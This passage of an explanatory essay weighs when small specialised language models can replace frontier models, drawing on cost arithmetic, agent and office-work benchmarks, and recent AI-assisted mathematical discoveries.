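The arithmetic also assumes that the large model can solve everything the small one can. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) study pairs of agents in which each can solve some problems the other can't. They write about people and machines but note that the same framework could describe two AI systems, although they think the gap in ability between two AI systems varies less from problem to problem than the gap between an AI system and a person.

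Suppose a small specialised model and a large general one are given the same 100 problems. Both can solve 30 of them, only the small model can solve another 25, only the large model can solve another 30, and neither can solve the last 15. If the large model goes first, it solves 60% of the problems it tries. If the small model goes first, it solves 55, including 25 that the large one would have spent time on without solving. The large model then solves 30 of the remaining 45, or 67%.

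This benefit would disappear if the large model could solve every problem the small one can. If the large model solves 90 of 100 problems, including all 60 that the small one can solve, it would solve only 30 of the 40 passed up to it. Its success rate would fall from 90% to 75%, so a good frontier model might look disappointing simply because it receives harder problems.

Failed referrals also cost money. In the first example, the large model still runs on 15 problems it can't solve. Its success rate would rise if the small model were trained to solve some of those 15. Training the small model on problems the large model already solves would lower that rate, but would still reduce the total cost if the small model is cheap.

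### When nobody knows which questions are hard

Workers in a hierarchy recognise their failures, and the manager in *Genius on Demand* knows every distance exactly. But a language model can give a confident wrong answer to a question that looked easy. On the line of questions, giving a hard question to the small model by mistake is worse than giving an easy one to the large model. Suppose the large model's premium, c, is 0.2 and a question might be at the known answer or 0.3 away from it. Using the large model on the easy version wastes 0.2. If the small model gets the hard version and doesn't realise that it should decline, its guess is worth −0.2 on average. The large model would have gained 0.62 after its premium, so the loss is 0.82.

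A careful company should therefore use the large model whenever there is more than about a 20% chance that the question is the hard one. At c = 0.02, a 2% chance is enough. Poor sorting moves a lot of apparently easy work to the large model, even if most of it really is easy.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies users who can't see where a model is reliable. Gans compares the model to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the journey on the long ones, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. A walker who needs spans of less than 6 metres shouldn't cross, even though the simple average looks safe. A walker who can see the supports can use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

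In the formal version, known answers lie at random along the line, with an average of λ per unit of length. Relying on the model for everything is worthwhile only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user at that threshold gains nothing from doing so. Gans's formulas imply that the same user would gain about 0.34 per task if they could see each task's expected error and skip the worst tasks. Without that information, they would need a model with about 50% more known answers to gain as much.

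A bigger model is still uneven. With twice as many supports, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Users can learn from experience where a model fails, but Gans finds that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways. A company that divides work between two models has to learn where each one fails, and may have to start again whenever it replaces one.

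*Genius on Demand* also leaves out the frontier model's failures. It assumes that a genius always finds the exact answer at a predictable cost, but OpenAI's system failed on most of the mathematical problems in its larger batch. Allowing for failed attempts would reduce the value of genius most on remote questions, which would strengthen the case for starting at the edge.

### When answers last

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal and colleagues treat the knowledge that geniuses produce as "ephemeral". Each answer helps only the person who asked, so the next person with a similar question starts from the same single known point. In practice, people keep knowledge in use by publishing proofs, reusing code and distilling large models into small ones.

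Saving answers can have a large effect. With the same q of 0.25 and one known answer, routine workers achieve an average value of 0.25 across all questions. If geniuses answer one question on each side at d = 0.25 and everyone can use the results, a routine worker can attempt any question on the line, and the average value rises to 0.67. If nobody saves answers, the best mix of small and large models at a premium of 0.2 achieves only 0.64.

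Saving answers also changes which questions should come first. To help future routine workers, the best place for one new answer on each side is d = 0.375, halfway between the edge and the end of the line, which raises the average to 0.75. The edge-first rule is right for a company that only needs today's questions answered, but a laboratory that wants to make later questions easy should use its strongest model on questions farther from the edge. Gans studies the creation of knowledge in separate work.

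## How much everyday work can small models do?

Small models can already handle most short, clearly specified steps of office work at a fraction of a frontier model's cost. They rarely complete long projects, but as of late 2026 frontier models usually fail at those too. For the work in between, the choice between a small model and a frontier model depends mainly on how often the small model makes unnoticed mistakes and how much harm they do.

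### Calls that a small model could take over

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model use tools and act in several steps, and it may call the model many times to fulfil one request. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that most of these calls are narrow and repetitive. One call might turn a customer's sentence into a database search, and the next might copy the result into a form. The agent's software usually accepts answers in only one format, so most of a large model's abilities go unused, and an occasional answer in another format can break the program. Belcak and colleagues therefore expect a small model trained on that one format to be more dependable as well as cheaper.

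"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" reports that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes between a tenth and a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed to serve one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper also estimates the share of calls that small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary programs by reading the screen and simulating a user's clicks.

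Belcak and colleagues listed what each of the three agents uses its model for and judged which of those jobs a suitably trained small model could do reliably. They did not run a small model in any of the agents, so the percentages are informed guesses. The share of calls that could move to a small model is also larger than the share of the bill that would be saved. If all calls cost the same and 60% of them move to a model that costs a tenth as much, the bill falls by 54%. With a model that costs a thirtieth as much, it would fall by only 58%, because the calls that stay with the large model make up nearly all of the remaining bill.

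A company could replace these guesses with its own measurements. Belcak and colleagues suggest recording every call the agent makes, removing private data, sorting the calls into groups of similar tasks and training a small model for each group. They say 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough to train each model. They concede that the savings might not appear in practice, because a large provider can keep its machines busy with requests from many customers, while one company's specialised model may sit idle for much of the day.

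### Six levels of difficulty

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on the same 30 tasks, and scored 16,542 runs. Each model had eight simple tools for searching a small fictional database, checking constraints and submitting a decision. The tasks used no live websites or changing data, which can make a run fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

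The tasks are divided into six levels of five tasks each. The table shows the percentage of runs that GPT-5 and three of the small models each passed.

| Level | Granite 4 (3 billion) | Ministral 3 (8 billion) | Gemma 4 (26 billion) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions without tools | 84 | 75 | 100 | 80 |
| Make one tool call | 80 | 84 | 96 | 98 |
| Make two calls in sequence | 56 | 84 | 72 | 82 |
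| Choose a path based on a result | 16 | 56 | 59 | 51 |
| Combine sources that conflict | 4 | 16 | 32 | 42 |
| Plan at length under lasting constraints | 0 | 16 | 0 | 10 |

On matched runs of all 30 tasks, Gemma 4 passed 60.0% and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. Gemma 4 cost $0.0022 per passed task on a Mac and took 16 seconds, compared with $0.0327 and 41 seconds for GPT-5.

This tie is uncertain. All 20 points that GPT-5 lost on the easiest level came from one task, summarising an incident. It failed all nine runs, mainly because its paraphrases used technical words that the scoring program did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee count this as a real failure because smaller models passed the task. But a human reader might have accepted the summaries, and without the easiest level GPT-5 leads by about 3 percentage points. The three middle levels had too few matched runs to rule out a difference of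 10 points.

Karmakar and Chatterjee find frontier models' clearest advantage in long planning, where GPT-5 passed 10% of runs and Gemma 4 passed none. But Ministral 3, with 8 billion parameters, passed 16%, and its margin of error overlaps GPT-5's. So the advantage depends on which small model a company picks, and none of the models was close to reliable. Size was a poor guide to performance even within one family, as the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 did worse than the 8-billion one at every difficulty level. GPT-5 was no longer among the strongest models by May 2026, so a newer frontier model might have done better on the hard levels.

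The savings depend heavily on hardware. Karmakar and Chatterjee price the Mac at 50 cents an hour, which makes Gemma 4 about 15 times cheaper than GPT-5. On a rented data-centre chip at $2.50 an hour, it is only about 3 times cheaper, counting only the time the chip spends working. A company whose chip stood idle two-thirds of the time would pay about as much per passed task as a GPT-5 customer, unless the chip processed several requests at once.

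### Why long tasks separate models

Suppose a model completes each step of a job correctly with probability p, each error is independent of the others, and any error ruins the job. The chance of finishing n steps is then

pⁿ

A model that is 99% reliable per step finishes a 5-step job 95% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable per step finishes it 99.5% of the time. Few users would notice the difference. For a 50-step job, the figures are about 61% and 95%, and for a 500-step job they are under 1% and about 61%.

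An agent that can find and repair its own errors accumulates fewer of them over many steps. If it fixes nine errors out of ten, 99% reliability per step becomes 99.9%. This helps in programming, where a test suite shows the agent many of its errors, but an agent writing a market summary has no such test.

The *AgentFloor* results suggest that long tasks are also harder at each step. GPT-5 passed 98% of the tasks that needed one tool call. If every call had the same independent 98% chance of success, GPT-5 would pass about 96% of two-call tasks and 82% of ten-call tasks. Instead, it passed 82% of the two-call tasks and 10% of the planning tasks, which need 8 to 12 calls. Later calls in a planning task are harder because each call has to satisfy every constraint set earlier.

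The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5 stopped early in 63% of its planning runs, either after a few successful calls or before it had really started. Gemma 4 ran out of steps in 41% of runs and called tools that do not exist in 36%. As a result, Karmakar and Chatterjee found no remedy that helped every model. An explicit instruction to submit a decision raised Ministral 3 from none of five to all five runs of one planning task, but did not help four other models. When models were told to plan, then act, then submit, all four they tried it on did worse. Ministral 3 lost 33 points overall, often because it wrote a careful plan and then answered without using any tools.

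This is a problem for one of the main arguments in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. Belcak and colleagues expect agents to break complex jobs into pieces so simple that a small model can do each one. But a model has to plan how to break up the job, and small models are weakest at long planning. The pieces also have to work together. If a job needs all of its 20 calls to succeed, and a company moves 12 of them to a model that fails one more time in every 100 calls, the job's success rate falls by about 11%.

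### Training a small model to use tools

Training can close much of the gap between small and large models on routine work. *Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trained models with 8 and 30 billion parameters to handle jobs such as changing a flight or correcting an order. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote many of the training tasks, played the customers and graded the results. The tasks became more complicated in each round. For example, a simple booking might be extended to include the possibility that the flight is sold out and the agent has to look for a train. Some simulated customers tried to mislead the agent, for example by demanding cash compensation that only gold members could claim.

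Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score across seven sets of test tasks from 23.8 to 47.4, and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 36.2 to 50.2. The 235-billion-parameter model that helped train them scored 52.0. In Alibaba's own agent system, the gaps between the trained models and the large one were wider on some tests that require searching the web. On one such test, the trained models scored 50.0 and 52.5, and the large one scored 59.5.

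Lyu and colleagues say that small models still struggle with highly open-ended work and very long inputs. Theirs can read only about 40,000 tokens at a time, too few for some searches. The 235-billion-parameter model failed nearly half of the test tasks, so matching it is a modest standard. Because of these limits, Alibaba's pilot sends a request to the small model only when the system predicts that the model can handle it. Lyu and colleagues do not report how often that prediction is right, although the arrangement's value depends on it.

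### Office work in late 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance across 44 occupations. It did best on well-defined tasks whose prompts contained all the necessary information. Scores are far lower on newer tests in which the model has to find the information itself.

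*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested models on 70 spreadsheet requests written by professionals, each with its complete workbook. The best of 20 model configurations, using Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of attempts, and the median configuration did so in 19.3%. Requiring every criterion to be met compounds errors, much as long tasks do. Each request has about 11 criteria, so if errors were independent, a model would need to meet about 92% of criteria to pass 38% of attempts, and about 86% to pass 19%. A reader checking one cell at a time might find the two configurations hard to tell apart.

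Models score even lower on longer projects. In AA-Briefcase, a test from the research company Artificial Analysis, models work through thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the top model, Claude Fable 5, fully completed 3% of the tasks. The cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Fable 5. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by comparing several sources.

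SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, released the GDPx benchmark in November. Its tasks have a default limit of eight hours and cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. One finance task, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, is a mock company takeover for which the model has to search about 2,000 files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 12%, at a cost of $51.41 per task, or about $430 per completed task. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% at $16.29 per task, or about $150 per completed task. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored 5.4%, and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 2.7%. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores, and GPT-6 Astra would have come first if the three affected fields were excluded.

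On the hardest office tasks, frontier models can lose nearly all of their lead because every model does badly. *EvoCowork* (2026) tests models on 240 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and presentations. On expert tasks that require several office programs together, all five models compared scored between 3.5 and 6.1 out of 100. On expert tasks that require only one program, GPT-6 Astra led in presentations, but the open-weight Kimi K3 led in documents and spreadsheets. Scores also depended heavily on the software connecting a model to its tools, with GLM 5.3 ranging from 22 to 42 overall across four such programs.

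Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 are cheap to use but very large, so these tests are weak evidence about models that fit on a laptop. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests whether models can operate desktop programs. A smaller Qwen model, with 125 billion parameters, completed 55.1% of the tasks, the best result for an open-weight model, and did better than a related model with 27 billion. Open-weight models score over 80% on the older OSWorld test, so a company that relied on that test would overestimate how well these models handle unfamiliar systems.

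Factual knowledge is easier to supply from outside the model. *ORQA* (2026) tested models on questions from many occupations, and the open ones scored between 33.9% and 40.8%. Frontier models with a web search tool reached 78% to 80% on multiple-choice questions, but without search even the best models got more than a third wrong. A small model with good search might therefore make up some of the difference, at least where the answer is on a page it can find.

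Test designers look for tasks that current models fail, and *ORQA* leaves out trivial questions, so all these scores probably understate performance on everyday requests. Big Technology reviewed an app meant for such requests, Meta's personal agent Muse, which connects to services such as Gmail. The reviewer had expected Muse to fail, partly because it does not use a frontier model, but found that it worked quite well. This is one person's experience with an app that had fewer than a million daily users.

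### Routing and escalation

With routing, a set of rules or a small classifier predicts whether the small model will succeed at a request, then sends the request to either that model or the frontier model. The chosen model's answer is final. With escalation, the small model answers first, a check accepts or rejects its answer, and the frontier model redoes the rejected jobs from the start. The check might be a software test, a rule such as "the invoice lines must add up to the total", or the small model's stated confidence.

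Take a job with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, roughly a long report and a few pages of reply. At the September 2026 prices that Big Technology reported, GPT-6 Astra costs $0.10 for the input and $0.10 for the output. Meta's Muse Spark costs $0.0125 and $0.0085. If Muse Spark tries every job and 20% go on to GPT-6 Astra, the average cost is

$0.021 + 0.2 × $0.20 = $0.061

The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming both models use the same number of tokens.

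| Arrangement | Average cost per job |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra does every job | $0.200 |
| Muse Spark does every job | $0.021 |
| A free, perfect router sends 20% to GPT-6 Astra | $0.057 |
| Muse Spark tries every job, a free check escalates 20% | $0.061 |
| Muse Spark tries every job three times, 20% escalated | $0.103 |
| GPT-6 Astra reads and checks every answer, 20% escalated | at least $0.181 |

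Perfect routing saves less than half a cent compared with escalation, because a failed attempt by the cheap model costs so little. Checking the cheap model's answer is a bigger concern. If the frontier model has to read the whole job to judge the answer, its input alone costs $0.12, and escalation saves almost nothing. Escalation works best when the check is cheap and accurate, as it is for code with good tests.

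A company can check a small model's work without the frontier model by running each job three times. If the answers agree, the company accepts them, and if they differ, it escalates the job. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues use this method, called a self-consistency cascade, in *Inference-Time Distillation* to lower the cost of agents without retraining a model. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that smaller models are often more consistent across runs than larger ones, even though they are less accurate, so agreement between their answers may be weak evidence that they are right. It also finds that larger models are generally better at estimating how likely they are to be right, so a small model's own confidence is a doubtful basis for deciding when it needs help.

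### The price of an unnoticed error

Escalation deals only with the errors that the check catches. In the example, it saves $13.90 per 100 jobs compared with using GPT-6 Astra throughout. If an unnoticed error costs $10, about 1.4 extra errors per 100 jobs cancel that saving. If the error is in a draft and costs 50 cents to fix, it takes about 28. For a $100 error, such as a wrong payment, one extra error in about 720 jobs is enough.

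Frontier models make unnoticed mistakes too, so only the additional ones a small model makes should count against it. The failures in AA-Briefcase even suggest that a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak one's, because its work looks finished. If failed tasks are escalated to a larger model, a small model that fails obviously could be safer to use than a better one whose mistakes look plausible.

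Most companies would struggle to measure such small differences. Suppose the frontier model makes 2 unnoticed errors per 100 jobs and the cheap arrangement makes 3.4. To detect the difference by usual statistical standards, a company would have to check about 2,100 jobs from each by hand, which would take 700 hours at ten minutes a job. Automated tests can help where the right outcome is clear. *ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench, which plants misleading records in 600 business workflows and then checks whether the final state of each system is correct.

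### Savings in practice

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 4 December 2026) reports a banking experiment with a larger saving than the example. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model because the same prompt can cause different models to fail in different ways. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar tested three budget settings on tasks that weren't used for tuning.

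The 7% excludes developers' time, which can outweigh the saving. If a company spent $10,000 on tuning to cut the cost of a $0.20 job by 93%, it would need to run about 54,000 jobs to recover the money. The method also requires some way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark does this automatically, but a bank answering real customers may not learn for weeks that an answer was wrong.

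The AI bill for a prototype at the software company Atomic Object rose from $1.58 a day in July 2026 to $6.33 a day in early August, so a developer looked for an open-weight model to replace the frontier model it used. The company's *How to Move an AI App from a Frontier Model* reports that cheaper models were easy to find, but finding one that could do the work took up the rest of the experiment. At the August rate, even a free model would have saved only about $190 a month.

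Banks can spread such costs over far more requests. Santander says that smaller, specialised models reduced its serving cost from about €5 to €0.03 per interaction in selected experiments, according to The Paypers' *Santander optimises banking AI with NVIDIA*. In a separate customer service experiment, a more efficient model cut costs by more than half. The bank chose which experiments to publicise and announced them as part of a partnership with NVIDIA, so the larger saving is probably close to the best case.

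Revolut, a digital bank, cut its inference costs by as much as 90% by replacing Claude with Z.ai's GLM models on its own hardware, according to TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*. The bank uses the models mainly for coding and reports that its programmers became more productive once they no longer had to watch their token budgets. The replacement is not small in the usual sense, since it needs about 380 gigabytes of memory and Revolut runs 56 Nvidia B200 chips. TechRadar notes that the bank must also pay for hardware, electricity and maintenance. The example supports using cheaper models at work, but it is weak evidence that laptop-sized ones would be enough.

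### Paying for the best

Nathan Lambert predicts that professionals will keep paying for the best models, which implies that many will turn these savings down. In Interconnects, he compares them to the many customers who buy an iPhone rather than save money by putting up with an Android's small annoyances, and he thinks performance matters even more at work.

The arithmetic supports him when a person is waiting for the answer. GPT-6 Astra, the frontier model, costs about 18 cents more than Muse Spark for the example job. If an employee costs $60 an hour, it makes up the difference by saving 11 seconds of reading or correction. An employer who pays $2,000 a month for an AI subscription instead of $200 needs an 18% increase in output from someone who costs $10,000 a month to break even. That is much harder to achieve, though some programmers may well manage it.

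This argument is much weaker for work that nobody watches. Using a slightly cleverer model to sort a million support messages overnight doesn't save anyone time, and the token bill may be the main cost. Lambert accepts this, and writes that many businesses want to switch to open models, though he thinks they still perform too poorly on tasks unlike those in their training. But he expects companies to adopt an open model for a niche task once it is good enough, and then to keep it because setting up a replacement is expensive.

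### Good enough

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) thinks that, for many uses, language models may be close to the point where extra ability isn't worth its price. He doubts, for example, that someone asking for a taco recipe needs a model that can settle mathematical conjectures. He compares language models to airliners. In the 1960s Boeing put most of its hopes in a supersonic passenger plane and treated the 747 as a secondary project. Sixty years later airliners still resemble the 747, because halving flight times did not justify the expense.

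Raffel also retells Simon Willison's account of asking Claude Fable to fix a small fault in a user interface. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, and in the end changed two lines of code. Raffel believes a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and that the stronger one mainly let its user be lazy.

Lambert could reply that using the frontier model out of laziness is worth the money, because somebody would have had to build those tools for the weaker model, and an hour of a programmer's time costs more than a great many tokens. Raffel's remedy makes sense for a company that fixes hundreds of similar faults and can reuse the tools, but for a single fault the frontier model may be cheaper, even with the wasted work.

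The comparison with aircraft also leaves out reliability. A 747 is slower than a supersonic plane but takes its passengers to the same place, while a cheaper model sometimes produces nothing usable. Models are good enough in Raffel's sense for recipes and many short office tasks. But users would still benefit a lot from a better model on a spreadsheet request where even the best current one fails most of the time.

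### When adoption is the bottleneck

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that stronger models do not remove the main obstacles to everyday use. Developers have to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn how to use it, and organisations may have to change their procedures or wait for a change in the law. They distinguish deployment (making a model available) from diffusion (people using it in their work). They point out that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, under 1% of users chose them on any given day.

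Most people were content with the weaker option, which is some evidence for small models, but many had apparently never picked the stronger model from the menu and might still have had a use for it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with an automatic switch between models, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The switch is a form of routing, and here it sent more work to the stronger model. These figures come from 2025, and habits have probably changed since.

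If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the price of tokens also matters less. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products. Closing that gap costs money whichever model is used. If a hospital spends a year on staff training, legal review and new procedures before it uses any AI, the difference between $0.20 and $0.06 per job may hardly matter. Cheap models make the most difference where price was the obstacle, as it was for Revolut's programmers, who started out under strict budget limits.

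## Does scientific research need the largest models?

Frontier models produced the best-known mathematical results of 2026, and there is little evidence that small models could have done the same. The case for using the largest models is much weaker in other kinds of research. Researchers have set records with an open-weight model, for about $500 a problem, on problems where a computer can score each attempt. Specialised models lead in predicting weather and protein structure. Progress in much of biology depends on slow, expensive experiments that a stronger language model can't replace.

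### Three results in mathematics

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. A rescaled grid does better, with

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has shown that δ can be 0.014.

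OpenAI's model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and unavailable to the public. Its proof applies algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers, to a question about points on a page. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, agrees that the model invented nothing fundamentally new. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AI systems can explore difficult routes for longer than people can without being overwhelmed. A large general model seems well suited to this kind of work, which requires knowledge of two distant fields and a long argument without mistakes.

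The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a three-dimensional map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle.

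In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why a brute-force search was unlikely to find this map. Its determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. Three polynomials of the same degree as the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) notes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had used the model to find the counterexample. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an ordinary subscription would have been enough. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, then showed how to find a counterexample with elementary mathematics, but he already knew that one existed.

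PSI's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November came from an Anthropic model that was not yet public. So the public could use the winning model in only one of the three cases.

### Would a smaller model have managed?

AI companies have good reason to try their strongest model first, so their successes are little evidence of whether a weaker model could have done the same. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation. That is useful, but running a model for longer is different from using a larger one. A better test of dividing work by model size would give a frontier model and a small one the same budget and the same open problems.

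A second company's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, has solved the unit distance problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic staff gave the problem to separate copies of the model, then had one copy summarise the ideas and pass them to others. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. Mythos is also a frontier model, and Anthropic's team picked the problem knowing an AI had already solved it.

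Earlier attempts are some indirect evidence that weaker models fall short. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini in January to evaluate 700 open conjectures from a website kept by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. If the unit distance problem was among the 700, Gemini did not solve it.

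However, mathematical research has not depended on unreleased models. Until May, most new AI solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using models anyone could buy. Two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, solved problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Price asks a chatbot for a solution, gives it to a fresh copy to check, and repeats this until the answer looks workable. Professional researchers use public models too. Scientific American reports that two teams submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, and both credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. These were some of the strongest models on sale, so the examples don't show that a small model would be enough.

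A small model might make up for its weakness by trying many times, but this depends on how its chances of success are spread across problems. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, roughly estimates that GPT-5.5-Pro solves 0.4% of minor open problems at the first attempt. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 0.4% chance, 1,000 attempts would solve a given problem 98% of the time. But if the model can solve a few problems and not the rest, most of those attempts are wasted. Rybin thinks the second case mostly holds, though he wants more experiments. He also observes that longer reasoning improves results more than repeated sampling does, which puts models that lose track of long arguments at a disadvantage.

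Saving money is a poor reason to use a small model on a famous conjecture. Rybin estimates that the tokens for the unit distance proof cost under $100, assuming that the model's full reasoning was 20 times as long as the 120-page summary of it. That assumption could easily be wrong, and the estimate leaves out failed attempts. But even if the real cost was $1,000, a model that was 90% cheaper would save $900, which is very little compared with the value of settling a question that had been open for 80 years.

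### Searching with a score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the system that improved Google's data-centre scheduling, uses a cheap model for part of the discovery itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop that imitates natural selection:

1. The system keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution.
2. A language model takes some of the better programs and changes them.
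3. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores each new program.
4. The best programs become the starting material for the next round.

Google DeepMind (2025) split the language model's job between two models. Gemini Flash, its fastest and most efficient model at the time, explored a wide range of ideas, while the more powerful Gemini Pro made deeper suggestions. The models had different roles, but both did research. The evaluator makes this practical because a bad idea from Flash wastes only the time needed to score it.

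Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that their system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, which nobody had improved on in this setting for 56 years, needs 49. CodeEvolve (2025), a similar open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Its developers also found that open-weight models gave good results for their cost.

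### Training on a single problem

AlphaEvolve changes the programs but never the language model that writes them. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method that also trains the model as it works. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. For each problem, they ran 50 rounds in which the model made 512 attempts and they then adjusted its parameters based on the scores. A run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500.

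Ordinary training rewards a good average, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore trains the model to increase

log(average of e^(βR))

where R is an attempt's score and β controls how much the best attempts count. Suppose a safe approach always scores 0.95, while a risky one scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.2 the tenth time. The risky approach averages only 0.57, so ordinary training would discourage it. With β = 10, and dividing the result by β to return to the original scale, the risky approach is worth 0.97 and the safe one 0.95. The method also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions, with a bonus for those it has explored less.

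The table shows results on three mathematics problems. The minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between members of the two sets occurs too often. The other two problems concern limits on how a function can combine with itself.

| System | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
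|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, second version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| 120 billion parameters, 25,600 attempts without training | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| 8 billion parameters, TTT-Discover | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| 120 billion parameters, TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

With the same training method, the larger model did better on all three problems. But on both inequalities, the 8-billion-parameter model with training beat the 120-billion-parameter one without it, so learning from failed attempts helped more there than a fifteenfold increase in size. On minimum overlap, the small model fell just short of the best human result.

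The gain from training was even larger in a competition to speed up an operation that AlphaFold uses. On one type of chip, the fastest program written by a human took 4,532 microseconds. The 120-billion-parameter model produced a program that took 9,220 microseconds without training and one that took 2,198 with it. But TTT-Discover found no significant improvement in a second competition of this kind, and it won a past programming contest by only about 0.01%.

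Using a cheap model saves a lot of money in this kind of search. At about 16,000 tokens per attempt, a run produces around 410 million tokens, which would cost over $20,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. However, a frontier model might need fewer attempts. Also, the systems compared with TTT-Discover in the table ran on Gemini 2.0, which was old by the end of 2026.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit the method to problems with a continuous score, where a slightly better attempt gets a slightly higher score. Many famous problems have no such score. The unit distance conjecture is about what happens as the number of points, n, grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points can refute it. At a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2. A computer can quickly check the Jacobian counterexample, which is a single map, but a map whose determinant is nearly constant may be no closer to a counterexample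 than any other.

Timothy Gowers, quoted in *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), has noticed that the most notable results from language models tend to be examples or counterexamples. Many examples are easy to check, which helps a model of any size. Searching with a small model also requires a way to tell whether a failed attempt was close. For now, frontier models have the stronger record on problems where there is no way to tell.

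### Models that reason and models that simulate

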